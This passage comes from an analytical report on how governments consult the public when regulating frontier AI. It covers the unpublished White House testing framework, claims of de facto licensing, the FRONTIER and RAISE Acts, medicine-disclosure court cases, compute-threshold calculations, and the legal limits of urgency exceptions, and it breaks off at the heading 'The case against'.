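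Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. A mix of officials would carry out the review. The government encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release.

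A public consultation would have been useful on several of these points. Without seeing any classified tests, security researchers could have asked what happens to dangerous models that developers use internally for months before submitting a near-final version, and makers of open models could have asked whether customers will come to prefer products the government has examined.

### The decision not to publish

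Trump's order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor asked the White House for its reasons but got no answer, according to *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Semafor's sources said companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the terms, which would defeat the purpose of a voluntary scheme.

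On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some portions, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details published. They argued that sharing the text only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

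The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and does not appear to have been published by early December.

The government's legal position on publication is weaker than its position on consultation. Section 552 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish its general statements of policy in the Federal Register, and the agency generally cannot use unpublished statements against anyone who had no actual notice of the terms. A small laboratory could rely on this if officials held it to the framework, but the companies at the August meeting could not. The government might reply that an offer to cooperate is not a policy of general application, or that the White House, not an agency, controls the document. No court appears to have considered the question.

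### Whether the framework is licensing

A licence is permission that a company needs before it acts. Trump ruled out any reading of Executive Order 14409 that would authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Critics believe the government introduced licensing anyway.

Their main evidence comes from June. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours. It regained limited permission to release Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiation.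 In a letter published by Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators set out this history and asked what notice, evidence and appeal an affected company could expect.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

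Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on 26 June that the order had created involuntary licensing, as its author had predicted at the signing. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The administration can reasonably reply that Trump's order lets developers submit models without requiring them to, and that officials have no power under the framework to stop a model's release. The exclusion of open models also fits poorly with a licensing system, which would be unlikely to leave out the models that spread most easily. The Congressional Research Service likewise described the order as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under existing export law, before the framework existed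 and because of a specific security problem, and could have done so without the order.

American courts have dealt with supposedly voluntary schemes before. In the late 1990s the federal workplace safety agency planned to inspect about 12,500 of the most dangerous workplaces. It offered to cut the chance of inspection by 70% to 90% for employers who joined a cooperative programme that demanded more than the law did. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit called the voluntary form "a veil for the threat it obscures", held that the programme was a legislative rule, and struck it down because the agency had not taken comments.

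The same court reached a different result in 2014 over Environmental Protection Agency guidance on coal mine permits. Mining companies felt pressure to follow the guidance because they needed the permits. Judge Kavanaugh held that pressure alone was not enough, since the guidance did not itself require anyone to do anything and officials could not enforce it.

The framework falls between these cases. The workplace agency had written its threat into the programme, whereas the framework has no known penalty for staying out. The government does not appear to have punished a developer for declining a review. Unless that changes, a court would probably treat the framework as voluntary. If the government issued an export order against a company that had just refused to submit its model, or an official's email linked such an order to a refusal, the framework would look like a legislative rule made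 without notice and comment. The government could try to defend it as a military function or as an export control, both of which are exempt, but the second argument would confirm that the review has compulsory powers behind it.

"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, when access to their models depended on government approval, but it is still a prediction about the framework. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises technology companies, suggests the prediction could come true without any threat, because voluntary frameworks that most of an industry joins tend to become the expected standard, and a company that stays out may face informal pressure. The firm also points out that the classified criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards.

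The framework fails most of the six questions whichever description is right. Three companies may have commented early enough to influence it, but the public could not comment at any stage, and nobody outside the government can see what the companies' edits changed. The framework would also be difficult to challenge. By its own terms, Trump's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and a patients' group could hardly show concrete harm from a document it has not read.

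### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace the framework with a law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill new in early August 2026, would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative and co-sponsor, told Nolan that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

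The bill's 180-day deadlines would leave little time for a full consultation. The White House reviews significant rules before an agency proposes them and again before it makes them final. Each review may take up to 90 days, so two full-length reviews would use up the whole 180 days. Even if each took only 30 days, an agency that gave people the recommended 60 days to comment would have 60 days left to write the proposal, read the comments, revise the text and answer every significant objection. After *Ohio*, a rushed answer is a good reason for a court to block the rule.

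Officials in that position may be tempted to issue an interim final rule instead. Congress could avoid this by giving the agency 180 days to publish a proposal and another year to finish the rule. It could also write the comment period into the Act, as it did in the Defense Production Act.

### New York's RAISE Act

The next public rulemaking on frontier AI may come from New York State. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish how they manage severe risks, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers, and gives the department power to make rules.

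State law requires New York agencies to take comments for at least 60 days after publishing a proposed rule, and for at least 45 days if they then revise it substantially. When an agency adopts the rule, it must publish an assessment of the comments and explain why it rejected any significant alternatives. A challenger normally has four months to sue. An agency can adopt an emergency rule without taking comments first, but the rule lasts only 90 days unless the agency renews it.

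The department's latest overhaul of its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers took 15 months, and people could comment on three versions. The department published an early draft for brief comment in July 2022 and a formal proposal that November, with 60 days for comments. It then revised the text and allowed another 45 days from June 2023, before adopting the final rules on 1 November 2023. If the department treats frontier AI the same way and starts in January 2027, it would finish around the spring of 2028.

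Some of the main questions will be settled by then. The legislature has already set the 72-hour deadline, so a developer that thinks it too short would gain nothing by telling the department. Consultees could have more influence over details, such as what an incident report must contain. The department will also need to reach beyond the banks and insurers that usually answer its consultations, because AI researchers and patients' groups are unlikely to read the *New York State Register*, the weekly that publishes its proposals.

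Congress might intervene before the department finishes. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, published shortly before Trump signed his June order, would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress enacted it, New York's consultation could produce a rule that the state cannot enforce.

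## Whether technical complexity and secrecy prevent an informed response

The White House has not explained why it kept its testing framework from the public. Governments that withhold technical material usually argue that outsiders do not need it, that it belongs to someone else, or that publishing it would be dangerous. English judges considered the first two arguments in cases about medicines, and their reasoning applies to much of the evidence behind frontier AI rules.

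### The economic model that Eisai could not run

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) recommended which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. It compared a drug's cost with the extra years of life it gave patients, adjusted for their quality of life. NICE usually accepted a cost of up to about £20,000 per adjusted year and rarely accepted more than £30,000. It estimated this cost with an economic model, which predicts a treatment's long-term results from shorter clinical trials.

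Eisai sold a drug for Alzheimer's disease. NICE had recommended such drugs for mild as well as more severe cases, then restricted the recommendation to patients with moderately severe disease. NICE gave consultees a read-only version of its model, so they could see the formulae and data but could not change an assumption to see how it affected the result. Eisai asked for a working copy and NICE refused.

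Casemine's summary of *Eisai Ltd. v. National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* sets out the arguments. NICE thought the read-only version was enough and that checking the model's quality was its own job. It claimed it owed a duty of confidentiality to the university that built the model. It also argued that releasing a working copy would take staff time and delay the decision by two to three months, and that no other consultee had asked for one. Eisai replied that NICE could set conditions and time limits, and that it already disclosed working copies of the models drug companies submitted.

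The Court of Appeal ruled for Eisai in *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2008). Lord Justice Richards found nothing in the university's contract that prevented disclosure. The health secretary had commissioned and paid for the model for this purpose, and NICE had already released the same information in read-only form. He thought a delay of two or three months mattered little in an already lengthy process, and that courts should be "very slow" to let cost or delay override fairness. NICE had been remarkably open in other ways, but he said this "cuts both ways", because it showed how important the exercise was.

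The court left the guidance in force. PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* reports that NICE had to release the working model, give consultees 42 days to comment on it, and pay the costs of Eisai's appeal. The House of Lords refused to hear a further appeal, and NICE accepted that it must release working models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

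### Evidence that belongs to somebody else

NICE had a better claim to secrecy in a case about osteoporosis. Its model used unpublished equations to predict a woman's risk of fracture. John Kanis, a professor at the University of Sheffield, owned the equations and had supplied them only after the researcher who built the model signed a confidentiality agreement. NICE therefore released no version of the model, because even with the equations hidden, anyone could have worked them out from its results.

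In the High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), Mr Justice Holman held that NICE could not simply break its promise of confidentiality, because doing so would be unethical and would stop researchers from trusting it. But fairness normally required NICE to disclose the working model and the data. NICE could promise confidentiality only exceptionally, when the material was important enough and it had tried hard enough to get permission to disclose it. Even then, it still had to take "all reasonable steps" to obtain the owner's consent to disclosure.

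NICE had not taken them. In February 2008 Kanis offered in principle to make his algorithms available and asked to meet NICE's chief executive to discuss terms. The chief executive sent a letter that never arrived and later exchanged short emails with Kanis, but did not phone or meet him. Kanis told the court that he would have let named people at each consultee see the working model if they signed confidentiality undertakings. Holman thought NICE should have explored that arrangement.

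### From a drug model to an AI evaluation

Suppose the fictional Frontier Model Office proposes to license models that score above a certain level on a test of hacking ability. If it published only a table of scores, consultees would be in much the same position as Eisai, unable to find out whether the scores would change if testers gave the models more attempts or better tools. Following *Eisai*, the Office should release the test in a form that others can run, with the scoring rules. An outside researcher could then vary the number of attempts and see how many models scored above the licensing level.

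This reasoning applies best when the government has commissioned the test itself. When a developer runs its own tests and supplies the results in confidence, the osteoporosis case is more relevant. The Office should accept secrecy only if it needs the results and cannot get them otherwise, and it should keep asking the developer to release them.

The comparison with medicines fails in several ways. Disclosing NICE's model endangered nobody, whereas publishing a good test of hacking ability may help attackers. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make later scores meaningless. The Office could reduce that problem by publishing a sample of the questions and keeping the rest secret. Rerunning a test also requires access to the AI model, which the developer controls and may since have replaced.

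The law may also require less disclosure for a general rule covering a whole industry than for guidance on particular drugs. The judges in *Eisai* thought NICE's work called for "an exceptional degree of disclosure", and the Court of Appeal distinguished the case a year later in a dispute about airline charges at Gatwick airport.

The drug companies were also outsiders asking to see a public body's evidence. In frontier AI, a developer often knows more about its model than the regulator does, and the outsiders who cannot see the evidence are rivals, academics and charities. Holman accepted that NICE had to treat consultees even-handedly. If the Office shows its test data to experts from one laboratory, it should therefore offer access on the same terms to experts chosen by a charity.

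The Office would probably meet the standard if it explained the tests clearly to everyone and let qualified people, independent of both government and the developer, repeat them. Not everyone who responds has to be able to repeat the tests. No court appears to have decided this for AI.

### Checking a compute threshold

A threshold based on computing power is easier to check than a test score, because anyone with the right figures can do the arithmetic. Regulators count floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

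A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, then adjusting its parameters to reduce the error. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) puts the cost of the prediction at about two operations per parameter for each token, and the cost of working backwards through the model to find the adjustments at about four. Together they account for the six in the usual rule of thumb:

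training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

Now suppose the Office proposes to license models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer says its new model falls below that. The model has 200 billion parameters, and the developer trained it on 8 trillion tokens:

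6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴

The developer seems to be right, by 4%. But this covers only the main training run. Developers often go on to use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many trial answers and the training process rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three costs for the tokens in those answers: writing them, running them through a reference copy of the model, and training on them. At two, two and six operations per parameter, that makes ten for each token. If the model wrote 500 billion tokens of trial answers, the extra cost would be:

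10 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 1 × 10²⁴

The total is now 1.06 × 10²⁵, so the model needs a licence. The developer and a critic could disagree about whether it needs one even if both calculate correctly.

The simple rule misses other things that matter to a regulator:

- Developers may train on text that another model wrote. In the guidelines published by the European Commission (2025), the cost of generating that text counts unless the text is publicly accessible, and it includes any text the developer threw away.
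- If a developer merges existing models, the Commission also counts the computing power used to train them.
- Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A respondent who multiplies by the full number will get too high a total.
- A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The Commission does not count the cost of training the larger model, even though the small one benefits from it.
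- Newer models can give better answers by reasoning for longer after someone asks a question, and training totals do not include that computing power.

To check whether a model is above the threshold, a respondent therefore needs the number of active parameters, the tokens used at each stage, and the regulator's rules on what counts. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, so an estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁴ could represent a true figure anywhere from about 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵. For this reason, the Office should also explain how it will treat models near the threshold.

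Respondents need to know how much computing power existing models used and what those models can do to judge whether the threshold is in the right place. Secrecy is a serious obstacle even for specialists. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that among companies with new reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its computing power. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees.

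Some of their proposals would make consultation easier. They think regulators should use thresholds only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. People can say whether that is too few without knowing what a floating-point operation is. They also suggest that companies renting out computing power could verify how much a developer used without seeing its proprietary information.

### Trade secrets, classified thresholds and dangerous detail

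Developers keep trade secrets to stay ahead of competitors, governments classify thresholds to protect national security, and both may withhold details that would help an attacker. In each case, the body running the consultation can still publish useful information.

| Kind of secret | Example | What the organiser can do | What respondents still cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The number of parameters in one company's model | Publish ranges, or averages across several companies, and show exact figures to named advisers who sign undertakings | Check one company's figure for themselves, unless they have an adviser |
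| Classified threshold | The score at which a model counts as dangerous | Publish the method: what the tests measure, who sets the score, how often it changes and how a developer can appeal | Argue that the score is too high or too low |
| Hazardous detail | The steps a model gave a tester for making a virus more dangerous | Summarise the result, black out the steps, and let an approved independent laboratory repeat the test | Judge for themselves whether the test was realistic |

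The AI Act obliges the Commission to protect confidential information it obtains while supervising developers, whereas American courts expect agencies to disclose the critical data behind a rule. Summaries and redaction can satisfy both aims, but only if nobody can calculate a trade secret from what is published. In the example above, a regulator that published the computing power used in the main training run and the number of tokens would also have revealed the number of parameters, because anyone could divide the computing power by the number of tokens and then by six.

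Giving advisers confidential access avoids that problem, but an adviser who has seen the data may not be able to tell her client what was wrong with it. A charity, for example, would then have to sign its response partly on trust. The organiser can help by agreeing in advance which conclusions advisers may repeat publicly.

When thresholds are classified, it makes sense to publish the method without the values. The White House did not publish even the method, although its framework is unclassified. The risk that developers might train a model to score just below an exact threshold is a weak reason for hiding it in the American scheme, because officials may share the threshold with developers.

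The law protects hazardous detail less consistently. The UK's Freedom of Information Act lets public bodies withhold information that would endanger people's health or safety, but they must weigh this against the public interest in releasing it. The American act has no general exemption for dangerous information. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that the Navy could not withhold maps of its explosives stores under an exemption for internal personnel rules. An American agency may therefore need another ground, such as classification, to withhold alarming test results. In either country, the consultation paper should state what kind of detail officials have removed and why, so that respondents can object if the category seems too broad.

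### What non-specialists add

Officials may doubt that ordinary people, even with all this information, have much to contribute to a technical rule. Some evidence supports this doubt. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. It excluded 10,452 short comments as unlikely to contain much substance, and individuals had written about 80% of those. Among the remaining, longer comments, individuals cited 38% fewer sources than businesses did in comments of the same length.

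A much larger study is more encouraging. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and used software to group the near-identical ones. A language model then classed about 30% of comments as technical, including nearly one in ten of those from individuals. A comment could qualify just by addressing a specific provision or citing a statute, and individuals rarely made mainly scientific arguments. But at that rate, 5,000 comments from individuals would include nearly 500 that engaged with a rule's details.

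Non-specialists also raise different subjects. Safety was the main concern in 39% of trade unions' arguments but only 2% of industry's, which concentrated on costs and jobs. An agency that heard only from companies would have learned little about accidents. Similarly, a hospital's IT manager may not know how developers train a model, but she can tell the Office how long her staff need to fix a security flaw that the model has found.

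Spangher and colleagues also found that agencies had adopted wording from 26% of the comments matched to provisions added to final rules, and from 11% of those matched to modified provisions. These figures rely on a language model's labels, and human reviewers confirmed 80% of the sample they checked. The figures cover all commenters, so they do not show how often agencies adopted a non-specialist's words.

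Lay organisations may want technical material as much as companies do. In the osteoporosis case, the National Osteoporosis Society, a charity, supported the drug company and told the court that without the model it could not check NICE's main calculation or test how far the result depended on the assumptions. A patients' group can hire or recruit someone who understands a model, but that person needs access to it.

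AI models may not reliably tell officials what the public would say. When Spangher and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5, only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched something a person had said about the same proposal. Arguments from experience made up 5.8% of people's points and 0.8% of GPT-5 mini's. Newer models may imitate the public better, but they still cannot report an incident that nobody has told them about.

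### Whether complexity favours large companies

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced participants can dominate rulemaking by supplying large amounts of technical information, which she calls "information capture". Spangher and colleagues think their data confirm this. Industry and law firms concentrate on cost and legal authority, which agencies must address, while individuals spread their comments across many subjects. This is good evidence that companies know which arguments officials must answer, but weaker evidence that those arguments succeed.

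Tran and colleagues found less support for the theory in AI policy. Businesses submitted 709 of the 2,664 longer comments, more than any other group. But in comments of the same length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles, so businesses did not overwhelm officials with published evidence. Citation counts leave out private meetings and unpublished data, though, and Tran and colleagues accept that companies have far more influence through lobbying and the media. A frontier developer can also describe tests on its own model that nobody else can run, which may persuade an official more than a long list of references.

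The mix of respondents also varies with how a government asks. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three consultations on AI:

| Consultation | Published responses | Who responded |
|---|---|---|
| US, on models with openly available weights, 2024 | 326 | 241 individuals; 39 firms and trade associations |
| Australia, on responsible AI, 2023 | 447 | 161 individuals; 136 firms and trade associations |
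| Colombia, on a roadmap for ethical AI, 2024 | 73 | 42 from academia; 18 from the private sector |

Companies were not the largest group in any of the consultations, but Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments for advertising too little and for not giving people the information they needed to respond. Australia did the most to reach people, with 12 meetings and online events that had 549 participants.

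A specialised question attracts a narrower group of respondents. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked how to secure AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies. Most of the organisations it lists are companies and trade associations, and none is a trade union, a hospital or a patients' group.

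Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any one company could capture the process, because the firms sell different parts of the technology and want different things. Those differences protect the companies from one another, but they do little for a hospital whose interests none of the companies shares. Few respondents defended even small developers, and only one, an association of app developers, directly warned that rules designed around the largest providers could shut out smaller ones.

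The Frontier Model Office could reduce this imbalance at modest cost by paying for a technical adviser whom several charities choose and share. The adviser could sign the confidentiality undertakings, check the compute estimates and rerun the tests, while the charities decided how much risk their members would accept.

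## Whether the speed of AI justifies less consultation

Governments also argue that AI moves too fast for ordinary consultation. A regulator that spends a year writing a rule for one generation of models may publish it after developers have started selling the next. The law in the UK, the EU and the US lets officials consult less in an emergency, but judges and the European Ombudsman have been sceptical of claims of an emergency.

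### Good cause in the United States

An American agency may skip notice and comment for good cause, which means finding that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish that finding, with its reasons, in the rule. Agencies often use this exception. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) cites an audit of the years 2003 to 2010, when agencies issued about 35% of major rules without proposing them first and relied on good cause for 77% of those, or more than a quarter of all major rules.

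Courts read the exception narrowly and want evidence in the agency's own records.

| The agency's reason for skipping comments | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Helicopters in Hawaii had had seven fatal accidents in nine months | Accepted |
| A hurricane had damaged telephone networks | Accepted |
| Officials expected a surge of Covid-19 cases | Accepted, although they had spent two months preparing the rule |
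| Energy companies would rush to build before stricter permit rules began | Rejected for lack of evidence |
| More people would cross the border while comments were open | Rejected twice, for lack of evidence |
| A manufacturer needed quick relief from the cost of a rule | Rejected, because nearly every rule costs somebody money |

Judges also ask whether the agency caused its own emergency. They have rejected claims that rules were urgent when officials had delayed them for six to eight months.

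A US agency would therefore probably lose if it claimed good cause simply because AI moves fast. AI will still be moving fast next year, so accepting that argument would extend the exception to every AI rule. Judges reasoned the same way about the manufacturer's costs. An agency would have a stronger case if it could point to a specific danger, for example with records showing that criminals were already using a released model to break into hospital computer systems.

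A government might also argue that announcing a proposed rule would cause harm. During the 1970s oil crisis, judges let the government freeze prices without warning, because sellers would have raised them during the comment period. The judges in the energy case distinguished price rises from construction, which takes too long to plan for a company to beat a deadline. Frontier AI includes both kinds of activity. A developer can publish a model's weights in minutes, so a proposal to ban publication might prompt the release that officials feared. But a developer cannot bring forward a training run that needs months and a new data centre.

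### Rulings since the White House's push

On 9 April 2025 President Trump told agencies to repeal rules that were unlawful under ten Supreme Court decisions, and to do so without taking comments where the good-cause exception allowed. The White House's *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* argues that keeping an unlawful rule is against the public interest and that comments are unnecessary when the law requires repeal. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules* largely supports this, on the view that the public can add little to a purely legal question. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's site replies that comments are unnecessary only for routine rules that matter to nobody. The post's view has the better precedent, since the D.C. Circuit held in 1982 that it is worth asking the public whether a regulation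 is defective.

No court appears to have ruled directly on the President's theory, and Hart-Curran and Kranz found in June 2026 that few agencies had used it. But agencies have claimed good cause on other grounds, and three cases show how judges now respond to those claims.

The first case concerned an interim rule, issued by the federal truck safety agency in September 2025, that made most drivers whose permanent home is abroad ineligible for a commercial licence. In the D.C. Circuit's *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2025), two of three judges suspended the rule that November. The agency had claimed a safety emergency but conceded that it lacked sufficient evidence linking a driver's home country to safety. By the agency's own figures, these drivers held about 5% of licences and had about 0.2% of the fatal crashes.

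Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 0.2% figure was unreliable because the agency had listed five crashes only as examples. She also pointed out that when the agency announced new training requirements in 2021, the number of licences issued nearly doubled in the last month before they began. Advance notice could have caused a similar rush this time. That was the agency's best argument, and the majority did not answer it in their order. The agency issued a final rule in February 2026, which the drivers are also challenging.

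The second case shows how an agency can avoid a ruling on skipped consultation by taking comments afterwards. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an interim rule giving steel mills until April 2027 to meet several pollution standards. It claimed good cause to skip prior comments because some of the old deadlines were close, then took comments and confirmed the new dates in December. Rao (2026), in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, held in July that the environmental groups' complaint about the missing comment period was moot, because the usual remedy is to make the agency take comments and the EPA had already done so. The court therefore never decided whether the EPA had good cause, although the steel companies had asked it to reconsider the standards 13 months before the interim rule.

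In the third case, Congress had limited certain immigrants' work permits to one year and introduced an annual fee for asylum applicants. Officials put both into rules without inviting public comment. Gorton (2026), in *Venezuelan Association of Massachusetts v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services*, allowed this for the one-year limit because the rule only repeated the statute. But officials had also decided to reject the applications of people who did not pay the fee within 30 days. Congress had not required that penalty, so the judge suspended it. On the same reasoning, if Congress ordered AI developers to report incidents within 72 hours, an agency could copy the deadline into its rules at once, but it would have to invite comment before punishing late reports with a ban on releasing new models.

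American judges are still strict about good cause when they rule on it. But an agency that takes comments promptly after issuing a rule may never have to show good cause in court, and the rule will have been in effect for months in the meantime.

### What the European Commission called urgent

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission prepared three sets of "urgent" proposals, on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farming. The Commission had prepared all of them without impact assessments or full public consultations. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) describes how far officials went to save time.

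Before the Commission adopts a proposal, its departments normally have ten working days to comment on it, or at least 48 hours under a fast-track procedure. For the sustainability proposal they had less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening in February. The Commission pointed out that every department had replied and that it had held a technical meeting on the Saturday morning. Anjinho doubted that all the departments could have commented meaningfully, and found no record of why the matter could not wait until Monday.

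When the Commission proposed loosening environmental rules for farming, it consulted the four main farming organisations but no environmental group. It could have consulted environmental groups in the same time. It published its supporting evidence more than nine months after the proposal and seven months after the law had passed. But its claim of urgency was stronger here than in the other cases. Farmers were protesting across Europe, some of them violently, and Parliament and the Council adopted the changes within two months.

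Anjinho accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly and must have some discretion over when. She objected that it set no limit on what counted as urgent, so anything its leaders wanted soon could qualify. She thought officials had confused urgent matters with political priorities.

The Commission responded in April 2026 with four criteria:

- a shock or crisis, including one that it anticipates
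- the potential consequences of not acting immediately
- legal deadlines
- a political context that creates a need for urgent action.

The first three could sensibly apply to AI. The legal deadline of August 2026 would have justified a hurried proposal to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, though not the other amendments in the Digital Omnibus. A model with new hacking abilities could count as an anticipated shock. The fourth, political context, would cover almost anything, including a commissioner's promise in a speech.

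When the European Ombudsman closed the cases on 23 June 2026, she called that criterion too vague and warned that urgent law-making could become the norm. The Commission had promised to record each exemption and explain it publicly, but she noted that this promise seemed to cover only requests from departments. In her three cases, the instruction had come from the top of the Commission. The Commission also kept its three-month limit for publishing the evidence behind an urgent proposal, so legislators may vote before they see it.

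### Urgency in the UK

English law has no general equivalent of good cause, but some statutes contain a similar exception. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can skip consultation when the delay would harm consumers. Where no such exception applies, judges treat urgency as one of the circumstances that determine what is fair, and ask whether officials made good use of the time they had.

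In the 1986 case where Mr Justice Webster ruled on adequate time, ministers wanted to change housing benefit regulations quickly and gave local councils only days to comment. He accepted that ministers could ask for a fast reply, but not one so fast that councils could not consider the changes properly. He still left the regulations in force, because councils had already adapted to them.

The pandemic ruling on children's social care followed the same approach. The judges objected that the consultation left out children's representatives, whom officials could have included in the same emails, but not that it was quick or done by email. Urgency shortened the consultation but did not justify asking only one side. In *Clifford*, where the government had created the hurry itself, the judge gave its timetable little weight.

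Ministers who act against a single company may also have to hear from it first. In 2009, without warning, the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. In 2013 a majority of the Supreme Court held that the Treasury should have heard the bank first, because doing so was practicable and would not have defeated the purpose of the order. A minister who suspended a frontier model without hearing the developer would have to show why even an hour's call was impossible or would have been dangerous.

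### How much time consultation takes

These rules matter less if consultation is not what slows governments down. In the UK copyright exercise, people had 70 days to comment out of the 456 between the launch and the final report. The same calculation for the EU Code of Practice and the proposed US reporting rule gives:

| Exercise | From start to finish | Open for comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
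| UK copyright and AI, December 2024 to March 2026 | 456 days | 70 days | 15% |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2024 to July 2025 | 345 days | 110 days | 32% |
| US reporting rule, October 2023 to January 2025 | 448 days | 30 days | 7% |

The EU figure is the sum of the 50 days for the first questionnaire and the 60 days for the three drafts. The American period runs from President Biden's order to its revocation because the rule never became final.

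The US Commerce Department took 317 days to publish a proposal after President Biden asked for one, and had not finished the rule when he left office 131 days later. Skipping the comment period would have saved 30 days. In Britain, consulting for four weeks instead of ten would have saved 42 days, or about 9% of the total.

Such figures understate the time consultation takes, because officials also have to write the paper and read the replies. But in the copyright exercise, officials finished that work long before ministers published their report, and much of the delay arose because ministers had to find a new policy after people rejected the old one. Without the consultation, the government might have saved that time by enacting the policy it in fact abandoned.

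Officials can also move quickly and still consult. The European Commission published its guidelines on which models count as general-purpose 87 days after opening the consultation on them, and it revised its main numerical threshold in that time.

Research on ordinary American rules supports the same conclusion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2009 that the 16 rules it studied had taken about four years on average. A 60-day comment period is about 4% of that. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the theory that procedure has "ossified" rulemaking, and found in 2010 that agencies still issued many rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed up some rules, perhaps because deadlines focus agencies' attention.

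Studies of how long rulemaking takes leave out rules that agencies never proposed. Thomas McGarity, the law professor best known for arguing that rulemaking has "ossified", or become slow and rigid, thinks agencies spend years preparing for lawsuits and avoid some subjects altogether. If so, officials lose time because they have to defend their responses to comments in court, and a shorter comment period would not help.

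### The case for moving faster

The strongest evidence that speed justifies less consultation comes from the spring and summer of 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the Commerce Department's 18-day suspension of two of the company's models was over by the end of June. A 12-week consultation that opened in mid-April would have closed in early July, too late for any regulator to use it in deciding what to do about those models.

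A consultation can also be out of date by the time it ends. In spring 2023, the British government asked whether to measure the computing power used in training. Developers did not yet rely heavily on reinforcement learning or on models that reason for longer before answering, so respondents were describing systems that worked differently from later ones.

Delaying a rule to consult on it can also harm people. If a developer's security is poor, hospital patients and bank customers are at risk during the consultation, and they may not know it is happening. The consultation does more to let the developer object than to protect these people.

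### The case against

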